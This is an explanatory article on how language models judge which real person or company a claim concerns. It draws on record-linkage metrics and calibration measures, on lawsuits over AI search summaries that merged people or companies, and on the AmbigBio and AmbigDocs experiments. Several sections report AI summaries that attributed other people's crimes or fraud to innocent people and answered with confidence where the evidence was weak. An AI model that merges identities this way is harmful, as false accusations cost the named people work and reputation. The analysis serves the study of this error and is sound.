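# Teaching language models calibrated uncertainty about which real entity a claim concerns

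## What it means to be unsure whom a claim is about

Identity attribution is the judgment that a claim, document or record concerns a particular entity, meaning a specific person or organization rather than a name. Language models make this judgment whenever they combine text from more than one source, mostly without saying so. A model can get every fact right and still attribute them to the wrong person, because many people share a name and a short text often contains little else to identify them. Statisticians and bibliometricians (researchers who measure scholarly publishing) have studied the same mistake in databases for decades. Their methods offer a way to examine how sure a model is about whom a claim concerns, and how sure it should be.

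In an invented example, a model has read a 2014 newspaper report that a court in Leeds convicted an accountant named Daniel Reeve of fraud. It has also read a short biography of Daniel Reeve, who lectures on tax law in Bristol. A user asks whether Daniel Reeve has a criminal record.

The model faces three questions here:

- Is the claim true of someone? Newspapers rarely invent convictions, so the model might put this at 99%.
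- Who is that someone? Accountants do become tax lecturers, but the name is not rare and the cities differ. Say there is a 30% chance that the report and the biography concern one man.
- Is he the person the user means? Say 80% that the user has the lecturer in mind and 20% the man in the newspaper.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer once the meaning is fixed. They combine the two as P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q), where q is the question, a is an answer and d runs over the possible meanings. If the lecturer has a record only if he is the convicted accountant, the probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 44%.

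That number is correct and not much use to the user. Hardly any of the doubt concerns the conviction; nearly all of it concerns people, and it comes in two kinds that call for different actions. The model can find out whom the user means by asking. Whether the lecturer is the accountant is something the user may not know either, and there the model needs more evidence, such as a birth date or an employment history. (In the split that Cole and colleagues make, this doubt falls on the answer side, together with plain ignorance of facts.)

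Models have done poorly at noticing that they do not know what the user means. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested five models on 539 questions, each in several versions. One version left out the context needed to tell what the question was about, and only a request for clarification counted as correct. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, and confidence scores computed from those answers were typically higher than those for ordinary wrong answers. A smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found that confidence scores degraded for those models too. The questions were vague rather than about namesakes, so the evidence for the Reeve case is indirect.

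### Neighbouring problems

Misattribution differs from fabrication. If the model had made up the conviction, a search for the source would find nothing. Here the search finds a real report with the right name in it, so a checker who only compares the sentence with its source will pass it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to guessing, which training and grading reward over admitting uncertainty. The incentive may well be the same for misattribution, since a grader who gives no credit for "I can't tell which Daniel Reeve" also rewards guessing, but the model lacks different knowledge in each case.

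Resolving pronouns is easier in one respect. When the biography continues "he joined the university in 2019", the reader looks in the same text for the person "he" refers to, and the writer of that text knew whom they meant and usually gave enough information to identify him. The biography and the court report, however, were written by different people. The reporter in 2014 had no reason to include the detail that would distinguish the accountant from a lecturer in Bristol.

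Entity linking comes closer. An entity linker matches a mention in a text to an entry in a fixed list, often Wikipedia. But the right person may not be on the list. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, give the example of Peter Blackburn, whose name appears on a 1996 news item from Brussels about British lamb. English Wikipedia had entries for a bishop who died in 1616, a member of parliament who died in 1870 and an Australian badminton player born in 1968. This Blackburn was a journalist with no entry. A linker that must choose one of the three will be wrong, and perhaps quite confident, since only one of them was alive in 1996.

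So "none of the known candidates" has to be a possible answer, and linkers often fail to give it when it is correct. On a standard collection of news articles, one version of the linker BLINK got 87% of mentions right when every mention had an entry. When unlisted mentions were included, its accuracy fell to 80%, and it recognized only 45% of the unlisted ones as unlisted. Zhu and colleagues hand-checked 300 of the "unlisted" labels and found about a tenth of them mistaken, which accounts for some of those errors but far from most. The problem is presumably worse for private people, because most have no entry anywhere.

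*Neural Entity Linking* (2020), a survey, lists four ways a system can conclude that a mention matches no known entity. The search may return no candidates, the best candidate may score below a minimum, a special "none" entry may outrank the real ones, or a separate classifier may reject the best candidate. The system in *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), which is based on a language model, uses one prompt to ask whether any candidate fits and another to ask which one.

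If neither the accountant nor the lecturer has an entry, a linker can correctly answer "none" for both without establishing whether they are the same man. *NASTyLinker* (2023) addresses this by sorting unlisted mentions into groups that should each correspond to one entity. This requires comparing mentions with one another, as the Reeve case does, rather than choosing an entry from a list.

### Counting the errors

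A system comparing two mentions can wrongly treat two entities as one (a false match) or one entity as two (a missed match). Harron, Doidge and Goldstein (2020), in *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies*, describe how both errors arise in health and administrative records. False matches happen when a system has given twins the same health service number, or when members of a household share a surname, gender and postcode. Missed matches come from misspelled names and people moving house.

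In text, different entities can share a name, and one entity can have several names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both. "Obama" may be Barack or Michelle, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are one team. A shared name is therefore evidence of a match, but not proof. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five test items in which two different historical people have identical names. All five models tested got every one of these items wrong when they saw only the names.

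To measure such errors, researchers sort pairs of records into a two-by-two table. Suppose a file holds 1,000 records, two for each of 500 people. A file of N records contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, as Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, note, which makes 499,500 here. Only 500 of them are true matches. An imaginary matcher might do this:

| | Same person | Different people |
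|---|---|---|
| Matcher links the pair | 400 | 200 (false matches) |
| Matcher leaves the pair apart | 100 (missed matches) | 498,800 |

Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, which here is 400 of 600, or 67%. Recall is the share of true matches that the matcher finds, which here is 400 of 500, or 80%.

Specificity, a measure used in medical testing, is the share of non-matching pairs that the matcher leaves unlinked. Here it is 498,800 of 499,000, or 99.96%, even though one in three of the matcher's links is wrong. With ten times as many false matches, specificity would still be 99.6%, while precision would drop to 17%. Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, recommends precision and recall because non-matches usually outnumber matches so heavily that false matches hardly change specificity. Accuracy has the same problem, since a matcher that never linked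 anything would score 99.9% on this file.

Reducing false matches usually increases missed matches, and vice versa. In an example from Harron, a strict matcher gets fewer than 1% of its links wrong but misses 40% of the true matches, while a lenient one misses only 10% but gets 30% of its links wrong. Harron thinks a system that guides drug treatment should avoid false matches, but one that sends screening invitations can tolerate some. The two errors may cancel out in an estimate of a death rate, but they cannot in an answer about one named person. A model that answers questions about Daniel Reeve is somewhat like the drug treatment system.

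A matcher can also abstain, meaning it declines to say whether two mentions concern the same entity. Answering "none of these" is different because it is a definite claim that can be false. Selective accuracy is accuracy on the cases the matcher answers. If it judges 60 out of 100 pairs and gets 57 right, its selective accuracy is 95%. This figure means little without the number of pairs judged, because a matcher can avoid all errors by never answering.

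To abstain well, a model needs a usable confidence score. Cole and colleagues tested several on PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and measured the share of questions it could answer while staying at least 80% correct. On unambiguous questions, the share was 45% when the score was the agreement among repeated samples, but only 9% when the model judged its own answer. Agreement also worked comparatively well on ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* is less encouraging about agreement, because a model that settles on one reading repeats it in every sample, so the samples agree whether or not that reading is the intended one. The results may differ partly because Cole and colleagues prompted the model to write out an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering it, which allowed the samples to diverge.

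### Stating a probability

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are right, so that claims it gives 90% are right nine times in ten. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) applies this definition to pairs of records, where the probability is that both records refer to the same entity.

The Brier score, a common measure of such probabilities, comes from weather forecasting. It is now usually defined as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score.

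Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. The same arithmetic applies to ten pairs of records, three of which refer to the same person. On the modern scale, a model that gives every pair a 30% chance of matching scores 0.21, and one that gives every pair 0% scores 0.30. The forecaster in Brier's example, who varied the probabilities with the occasion, did better, scoring just under 0.10. The constant 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one pair from another, so calibration alone is not enough. The Brier score also measures how well the probabilities separate matches from non-matches.

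The score also penalizes exaggeration. When a model assigns a match a probability of 60%, its expected score is 0.24 if it reports 60% and a worse 0.40 if it reports 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) builds the score into the reward for training language models.

A model can be well calibrated about facts but badly calibrated about whom they concern. Suppose it makes 100 claims about people in a set of biographies, each with 95% confidence. Ninety-five are true of somebody with the right name, but only 70 are true of the person in the biography. A grader who checks only whether a source supports each claim about someone of that name will find the model perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.05. A grader who checks the same claims against the person in the biography will find it overconfident by 25 percentage points, with a score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.21 it would have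 received by stating 70% every time.

Existing measurements seldom separate the two. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested models of the GPT-4o generation on short factual questions and suggested that similar names cause many errors on questions about people. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.72 for questions about people and also 0.72 for questions about dates and about numbers, so these figures don't show that names are a particular problem.

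*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often models were right about who a person was at each level of confidence they stated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it labelled its confidence "Very High", but only 44% of the time at "High". The accuracy of the same model at the same stated confidence can also depend on whether it can search the web. At "Very High", DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it.

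### Two fields that measure this error

Record linkage means deciding which records in one or more datasets concern the same entity when no shared identifier exists. Binette and Steorts trace the term to a 1946 paper by Halbert Dunn, who imagined assembling the records of each person's life into a book. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues automated the process for Canadian marriage and birth records. Their program compared names, initials, birthplaces and ages, none of them reliable alone, and linked two records when their agreement was sufficiently more likely in a true match than in a chance pairing. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were false. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory that allows abstention. Their procedure classifies each pair as "link", "do not link" or "possibly link", and is designed to use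 "possibly link" as rarely as the permitted error rates allow.

Author name disambiguation sorts publications that carry the same author name into one group per real author. *LEAD* (2025) describes it as a special case of telling entities apart when they have no unique identifiers. False matches are called lumping and missed matches splitting, and Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, argue for measuring them separately because their consequences can differ. Chinese names in Latin letters are particularly hard. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, note that "Wang Wei" can stand for 王伟, 王威 or 王维, among others. In their collection of 65,241 physics papers, 81,177 distinct names in characters became 68,601 in Latin letters. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among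 AI Subfields* (2026) cites a single author profile with 19,030 publications in the database OpenAlex, probably a result of such collisions. People find the judgment hard too. She and colleagues had two native speakers decide whether the authors in each of 80 identically named pairs were the same person. The two agreed on 70 pairs and disagreed on 4, and for the other 6 one of them could not tell.

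## AI search summaries that merged two people or two companies

Daniel Reeve is a made-up example, but real people and companies have sued over the same kind of mistake. A veteran in Maryland sued Microsoft, a Canadian fiddler sued Google, and two publishers in Munich won an injunction against Google. All of them said an AI-written summary at the top of a search results page had mixed facts about them with facts about another person or company. Only the Munich court has ruled on whether the summary was lawful, so accounts of the other two cases rest largely on allegations. Three cases are too few to show how common the mistake is, but researchers have measured that by having models write biographies for names that several people share.

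### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, is an Air Force veteran who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. According to his complaint, as summarized in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024), he heads the company Battle Enterprises, holds an MBA in aviation and is an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who, according to the research project Knowing Machines, tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

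In July 2023 the veteran sued Microsoft, alleging that its search engine, Bing, had added the other man's crime to his own biography. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* reproduces part of Bing's text, including "Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". It also quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who knew of no other website that connected the two men.

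The surnames are the same. The first names differ only in the order of two letters, which means less than it might seem because people often write Jeffery as Jeffrey. *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), a notice of the case by the law firm Akin Gump, also calls the plaintiff "Jeffrey." The middle name Leon appears in only one of the names, but this is weak evidence against a match, since many biographies leave middle names out. The life stories are much harder to reconcile. One man ran a business and taught, while the other received an eighteen-year sentence for something he did shortly after 2001. It is hard to see when one person would have done both, and anyone writing about him would have had good reason to mention it.

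Each half of Bing's text was apparently true of a different man, so a sentence-by-sentence check could have passed it. The text never stated the unsupported claim that the professor and the convict are the same man, but implied it by repeating the surname. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner call this "libel-by-juxtaposition". To catch it, a checker has to state the implied claim separately and look for a source that supports it.

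A better summary would have described the veteran's career and left out the conviction. It could also have said that the Jeffrey Leon Battle who went to prison for seditious conspiracy is a different person, which might help a user who sees both men in the search results. The two biographies justify that certainty. A system that had seen only the names should have been less definite: "A man with a similar name went to prison for seditious conspiracy. I found no source showing whether he is the same person."

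No court has decided whether Microsoft is liable. On 23 October 2024, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). The judge found that by opening a Microsoft account in 2003, Battle had accepted the company's services agreement, which sends disputes about Bing and the chatbot Copilot to an arbitrator. According to Microsoft, he accepted updated terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued, by clicking through a notice on his screen.

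### A fiddler and someone else's convictions

Organizers cancelled a concert that Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, was due to play on 19 December 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia. They had seen a Google AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender, according to his lawsuit and to press reports cited in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. The First Nation later apologized to him publicly, according to Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*.

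MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars. The overview allegedly attributed convictions to him for offences including sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm (105.9 The Region, 2026). It also allegedly described him as being on the national sex offender registry. He dropped the suit on 29 July 2026, so no court ruled on it.

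The false claims probably came from online articles about another man, according to Ground News' *Alleged defamation*. Press reports differ on whether the other man is also called Ashley MacIsaac or only shares the surname. The error is worse if only the surname matches, because a different first name should have nearly ruled out a match on its own. If the full names are the same, the evidence against a match has to come from elsewhere.

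Reporters who cover the trial of a well-known musician nearly always mention that he is one, so an article that doesn't mention music is evidence that the convicted man wasn't MacIsaac. Suppose reporters would leave out his music one time in fifty, and that the name and region alone made it even odds that the man was the fiddler. The omission then shifts the odds to fifty to one against, or a probability of about 2%. A second article with the same omission would lower the probability further, but probably not by another factor of fifty, because reporters copy from one another. For an obscure accountant like Daniel Reeve, an article that doesn't mention his profession is much weaker evidence that it concerns someone else.

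National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) notes that MacIsaac's politics, sexuality, cannabis use and on-stage antics had all led to salacious coverage. A system that judges by general plausibility might treat this as evidence that the sex-crime claims were about him, but it is very weak evidence, because plenty of musicians have a scandalous reputation and no criminal record.

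Attaching a well-calibrated probability would not make the accusation fit to publish. A biography that gave a 2% chance that this musician is a convicted sex offender could be perfectly calibrated and still lose him a concert. If wrongly accusing someone is fifty times as bad as leaving out a true conviction, a model should mention the conviction only when it is more than 98% sure that it has the right person. When asked a general question about MacIsaac, the model should therefore hedge by leaving the subject out. If a user asks directly whether he has a record, the model could reply: "I found reports about a convicted man with a similar name. They do not describe him as a musician, and nothing I found connects him with the fiddler."

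### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". (Google's autocomplete suggests the second word to people who type the first.) The AI Overview began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and ignored their letters. The shop supposedly also used several names, including Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, to make itself harder to identify. A second overview, six days later, listed Medienverlag24 as another name for the shop and added the claim that phone calls were followed by unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages.

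The publishing house and a subsidiary went to a regional court in Munich. The court's judgment of 28 May 2026 reproduces both texts (LG München I, 2026). The publishers said they had no connection with either company and that the overviews had mixed in information about other businesses.

The names of the shop and Medienverlag 24 both combine a German word for a publisher with the number 24, but this is weak evidence of a match because both parts are generic. Customers also complained about the shop. Google linked to reviews that described undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service, and to forum posts about unjustified payment reminders and changes of name and web address. However, the publishers sell books and magazines, whereas the phone-call bills were for things like business listings, and none of the pages Google linked to connected the publishers with the other companies.

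Different names would normally count against a match, but the overview presented them as an attempt to hide. Evidence that the companies were separate thus became a further accusation. This kind of reasoning is hard to correct because each new name that fails to match makes the supposed fraudster look more evasive.

The hedges in the overviews concerned the wrong question. One text referred to a "suspected" scam and the other to "indications" of one, which left some doubt about whether the conduct was fraudulent but none about which company had engaged in it.

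A hedged answer would have kept the two sets of complaints apart: "Some customers of Verlagshaus24 complain about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. A law firm warns about unexpected bills from another business. I found no source that connects the two." Google's system could evidently make this distinction, at least after the publishers had complained. By the time of the judgment, the same search returned new overviews that expressly warned users not to confuse the shop with a dubious business that appeared in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

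### Whose statement the summary is

German law distinguishes between a party that causes harm directly and one that contributes to harm someone else causes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave search engine operators only limited duties for the pages they list. It reasoned that an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote those pages and cannot investigate what they wrote, so it has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment here. It argued that the overview merely displayed other people's information, and that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation because Google could not know whether the companies were connected.

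LG München I held Google directly liable, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The page that Google listed first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. The court also took into account that the overview answered the query with "Yes", sorted the accusations under its own headings and advised readers what to do. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google chose to offer the feature and is the only one with influence over its algorithms.

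The court also thought that Google could have found the error. A search engine's operator can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors, though it may be unable to tell whether those pages are true. The court left open whether Google must make this comparison before anyone complains. The publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not made it.

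The comparison would have been easy in this case because the second overview included the explicit claim that the shop was "also known as" Medienverlag24. A checker could have looked for that claim and would have found it nowhere. The Battle summary is harder to check this way because it contains no such phrase.

Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that people remain liable for false statements even when others could look up the truth. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if they had to check every link anyway. In the MacIsaac case, if the reports are right, readers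 acted on a summary before finding out that it was wrong.

The judgment does not settle whether a visible hedge would have protected Google. A vague hedge would probably not have been enough, since the injunction also forbids claiming that there are "indications" of fraud by the publishing house. A statement that the bills might concern another company would have been different, because it would have told readers what was uncertain.

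PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the court also reasoned that if Google had only the limited duties of a search engine, the victims of a merged summary might have nobody to hold responsible. They could not sue the law firm, because it had written nothing about them, and Google would not have to act unless the error was obvious.

The identity question was whether the companies were separate. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed. Google offered no substantial evidence to the contrary, and the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the case. This finding came in interim proceedings, where a court works with quickly available evidence, and a full investigation might in principle reach a different conclusion.

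The court required Google to show that the seriously damaging claims were true. It considered the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection company much less damaging, so it required the publishers to show that this claim was false. Their sworn statement did not mention it, and they lost on that point. A matching system could use a similar rule and require stronger evidence of identity for a fraud allegation than for a business partnership.

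The court classed some of the accusations as opinions and accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression. But it gave that freedom little weight, because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction and rested on a false connection between companies. The trade magazine Security Management overstated the ruling when it reported that, according to the court, AI statements have no free speech protection.

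### The appeal and other rulings

Google disagrees with the decision and said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Security Management that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". That does not address the court's main point, that the connection between these companies appeared nowhere on the web pages Google had linked. The ruling was not yet final when Google responded, and a higher court may rule differently. For now, the order forbids particular statements about the two publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not require Google to check identities in general.

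Other German courts have also considered AI summaries. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a separate case in which a court dismissed a surgeon's claim but accepted that Google can be liable. Aveliq's *Google Must Own Its AI Overview Errors, Court Rules* mentions a Berlin ruling that conflicts with the Munich one. By late October, however, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. German law is therefore still unsettled, though at least one other court apparently agrees with the Munich court.

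In the United States, legislators may settle questions of AI liability before the courts do. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points to a 2025 California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm. The law does not specifically address mistaken identity, whereas some of the standards for credit bureaus that match people by name do.

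Liability of the Munich kind penalizes false matches but not missed ones. That should encourage companies to check whom a claim is about, but they could also avoid the risk by never connecting two documents about a person. A user who asked about a builder with a real fraud conviction would then not learn of it, and the builder would have no reason to complain. A company can avoid both kinds of error only if its system can distinguish strong evidence of identity from weak evidence.

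### The wrong person in the right story

Sometimes a model confuses two people whose only connection is that one article mentions both. The German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would present his work. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reported that the results described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had covered criminal trials, and Copilot had apparently confused him with the defendants.

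In Martin Bernklau's case, the name and the place were right, and presumably the articles were too. His role was wrong, because his name was in the byline and the crimes were those of people described in the text below it. A middle name or a birth date would not have helped, and neither would most methods of record linkage, which rely on such details. But the article normally makes clear who wrote it and who stood trial, so a model that reads it carefully has little reason to be uncertain. The right answer needs no hedge about identity: "Martin Bernklau is a journalist who has reported on criminal trials."

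The false statements in Keene v. Google may have arisen in a similar way, if they fit another man in the same story rather than a namesake. Suits over wholly invented claims concern a different failure, because those claims don't fit any other person. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges this kind of invention in a suit against Google that a Delaware court has allowed to proceed, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026).

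## Biographies written for names that several people share

Lawsuits reveal only the mix-ups that somebody noticed and thought worth fighting over. To test how readily models merge people, Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had five models write biographies for names known to be ambiguous. The models are long obsolete (the best was a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT), so the rates at which they merged people are out of date. The experiment still matters because it measured this mistake directly and showed that a common way of scoring factual accuracy misses it.

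### The AmbigBio experiment

Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name had an average of 4.6 entities in Wikipedia. For each name, a search program picked five passages of about 100 words, which together covered about 2.2 people on average. The model had to write a concise biography of "the person" using only these passages, and cite them. That wording suggests there is only one person, though the prompt also warned that some passages might be irrelevant. Each passage came with its article's title, which often included a label such as "(swimmer)", so the model had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

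The results were of three types:

- One biography of one person. A paragraph about John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician, drew only on his own article.
- One biography that mixes several people. A paragraph about John Hemming began with an explorer born in Vancouver in 1935, sent him to Clapham Grammar School and gave him a physics degree from Oxford. The school and the degree belonged to two other John Hemmings.
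- Several separate biographies. A paragraph about Joseph F. Smith described a Mormon church president born in 1838 and then a Pennsylvania congressman born in 1920.

Only the mixed biography misleads the reader. In the paper's main example, Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death year to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports every statement in the biography, yet a reader will conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

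Citations don't prevent a biography from mixing up people who share a name. The usual measure, citation recall, counts a sentence as well cited if it has at least one citation and the cited passages support it. A sentence about Hanley's birth that cites the swimmer's article passes, and so does one about his death that cites the other man's. Chiang and Lee argue this from the definition of citation recall rather than from data. The models in their experiment cited properly only 55% to 73% of the time, so there was no set of well-cited biographies to examine, but the argument still holds. Comparing the text with its sources would have exposed the error in the Munich case, but every sentence about Hanley is supported by its source. A reader who opened both citations might notice that the articles have different titles.

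### Two ways to score a merged biography

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short statements called atomic facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. If A is the set of facts in a text, |A| is their number and C is the source (here all of Wikipedia), then

FActScore = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every fact a in A, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

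Chiang and Lee proposed a variant, D-FActScore, that first sorts the facts into groups A₁, A₂ and so on. Two facts go into one group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they concern the same individual. Each group Aᵢ is then paired with the Wikipedia article Cᵢ that fits it best, and only that article counts as support:

D-FActScore = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a],

where the inner sum runs over the facts in group Aᵢ.

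Suppose that Daniel Reeve the lecturer and Daniel Reeve the accountant are different men, each with a Wikipedia article. A model writes, "Daniel Reeve lectures on tax law in Bristol. He joined the university in 2019. A court in Leeds convicted him of fraud." This text contains five facts: he lectures on tax law, he works in Bristol, he joined in 2019, a court convicted him of fraud, and the court was in Leeds. Wikipedia supports all five, so FActScore is 5/5, or 100%. D-FActScore puts all five in one group because the text reads as if it were about one man. The lecturer's article supports three of them and the accountant's supports two, so D-FActScore uses the lecturer's article and the score is 3/5, or 60%. If the model had written "a different Daniel Reeve, an accountant, was convicted", there would be two groups, and the score would be (3 + 2)/5, or 100%.

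*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of FActScore, states the original measure's assumptions. One is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap, which fails when two people share a name. Another is that all facts carry equal weight. D-FActScore keeps this second assumption, which is a bad one for accusations. A biography with nineteen correct facts about the lecturer and one about the other man's conviction would score 95%.

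### What the raters found

Three hired fact-checkers scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. Tulu, like Llama, was an open model.

| | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People it actually draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gap between the two scores is the share of facts that were true of somebody with the name but not of the person the text seemed to describe. For Llama it was 16.4 points, or about one fact in six. A typical biography had 21 facts, so three or four would belong to someone else. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, but about one fact in sixteen was still attributed to the wrong person.

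The two scores also rank Llama and Tulu differently. Llama had the higher FActScore because it tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made each sentence accurate. Tulu copied less but was better at separating people with the same name. A developer who chose between them on FActScore would have picked the model that more often merged different people into one.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Two raters read the same text for only ten biographies per model. For Llama, they agreed on how many people the text described in nine of the ten biographies, but on only 74% of the individual facts.

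To cover all 500 names and all five models, Chiang and Lee used GPT-3.5 to extract and group the facts and ChatGPT to check them. This automatic scorer ranked the three models in the same order as the raters, but it was lenient, giving Llama 86.4 on biographies that the raters had scored at 78.4. It is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much they merge people who share a name.

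By that scorer, a larger model barely helped: Llama-70b-chat got 86.4 and Llama-13b-chat got 86.0. The larger model included more people per text but still mixed them up. Showing the models two worked examples with ambiguous names, rather than unambiguous ones, did not reliably help either. Scores rose by one to three points for three models and fell by one to two points for the other two. This may reflect the examples more than the models, since each sample answer described just one person and so didn't show the models what a set of separate biographies should look like.

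When the passages covered several people but a model wrote about just one, it chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia article only 45% to 55% of the time. Picking at random from two or three candidates would select that person somewhat under half the time, so the models did little better than chance. That is a poor way to guess whom the user means, because people who type a name presumably mean the best-known person with that name more often than not.

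### Putting the identity into the fact

D-FActScore corrects the scoring by grouping facts. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) instead tried to add enough detail to each fact for a checker to know whom it concerns. For example, "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" becomes a claim about Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, so an article about an athlete of the same name should no longer support it.

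They tested this on 726 claims from the AmbigBio biographies that humans had already labelled. Given the bare facts, an automatic checker correctly rejected only 22.4% of the claims that humans had marked as unsupported. The best of three rewriting methods raised this to 38.8%, so the checker still accepted about six in ten. Adding detail can also cause problems, because it gives the checker more to verify. If the rewritten claim includes Jansson's date of birth, an article about the right woman may fail to support the claim only because the article doesn't mention the date.

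### Questions with several right answers

Biographies leave the model free to choose what to include. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) instead uses specific questions, such as "What is the state where Judge Day was born?" The model received Wikipedia passages about several judges of that name, each with a different answer. The full set has 36,098 such questions about 102,624 entities, including places, organizations and albums as well as people.

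Answers fall into five categories. The table gives GPT-4's results on 500 questions, first with no worked examples and then with two that showed a complete answer.

| Category | For Judge Day | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives all three judges' full names, each with his state | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | Does this for only one or two of them | 25% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 12% | 3% |
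| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" | 21% | 13% |
| No answer | States that the passages do not contain the information | 3% | 1% |

Without examples, all five models in the test merged entities at similar rates, between 19% and 23%, although their rates of complete answers ranged from 7% to 39%. The models could evidently read the passages, since they usually found the right answer and the right entity when given one passage at a time. They had trouble when given passages about different entities together.

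Here, unlike in AmbigBio, the examples helped GPT-4, probably because they showed the behaviour the researchers wanted. One example began by noting that the passages mentioned two Griswold Houses. But the merging rates of the other four models changed by less than two percentage points, and one of those four gave fewer complete answers than before.

Some merged answers are easier to spot than Hanley's biography. In one answer from Llama2-7b, Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again from October 19, 1829, to July 4, 1838". A reader who notices that these dates are about a century apart will suspect two senators. A merger is more dangerous when the details are compatible, such as a swimmer's birth in 1936 and a death in 1970. The categories don't separate obvious mergers from plausible ones, so 21% is not the rate at which GPT-4 would have misled readers.

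### Newer models and search agents

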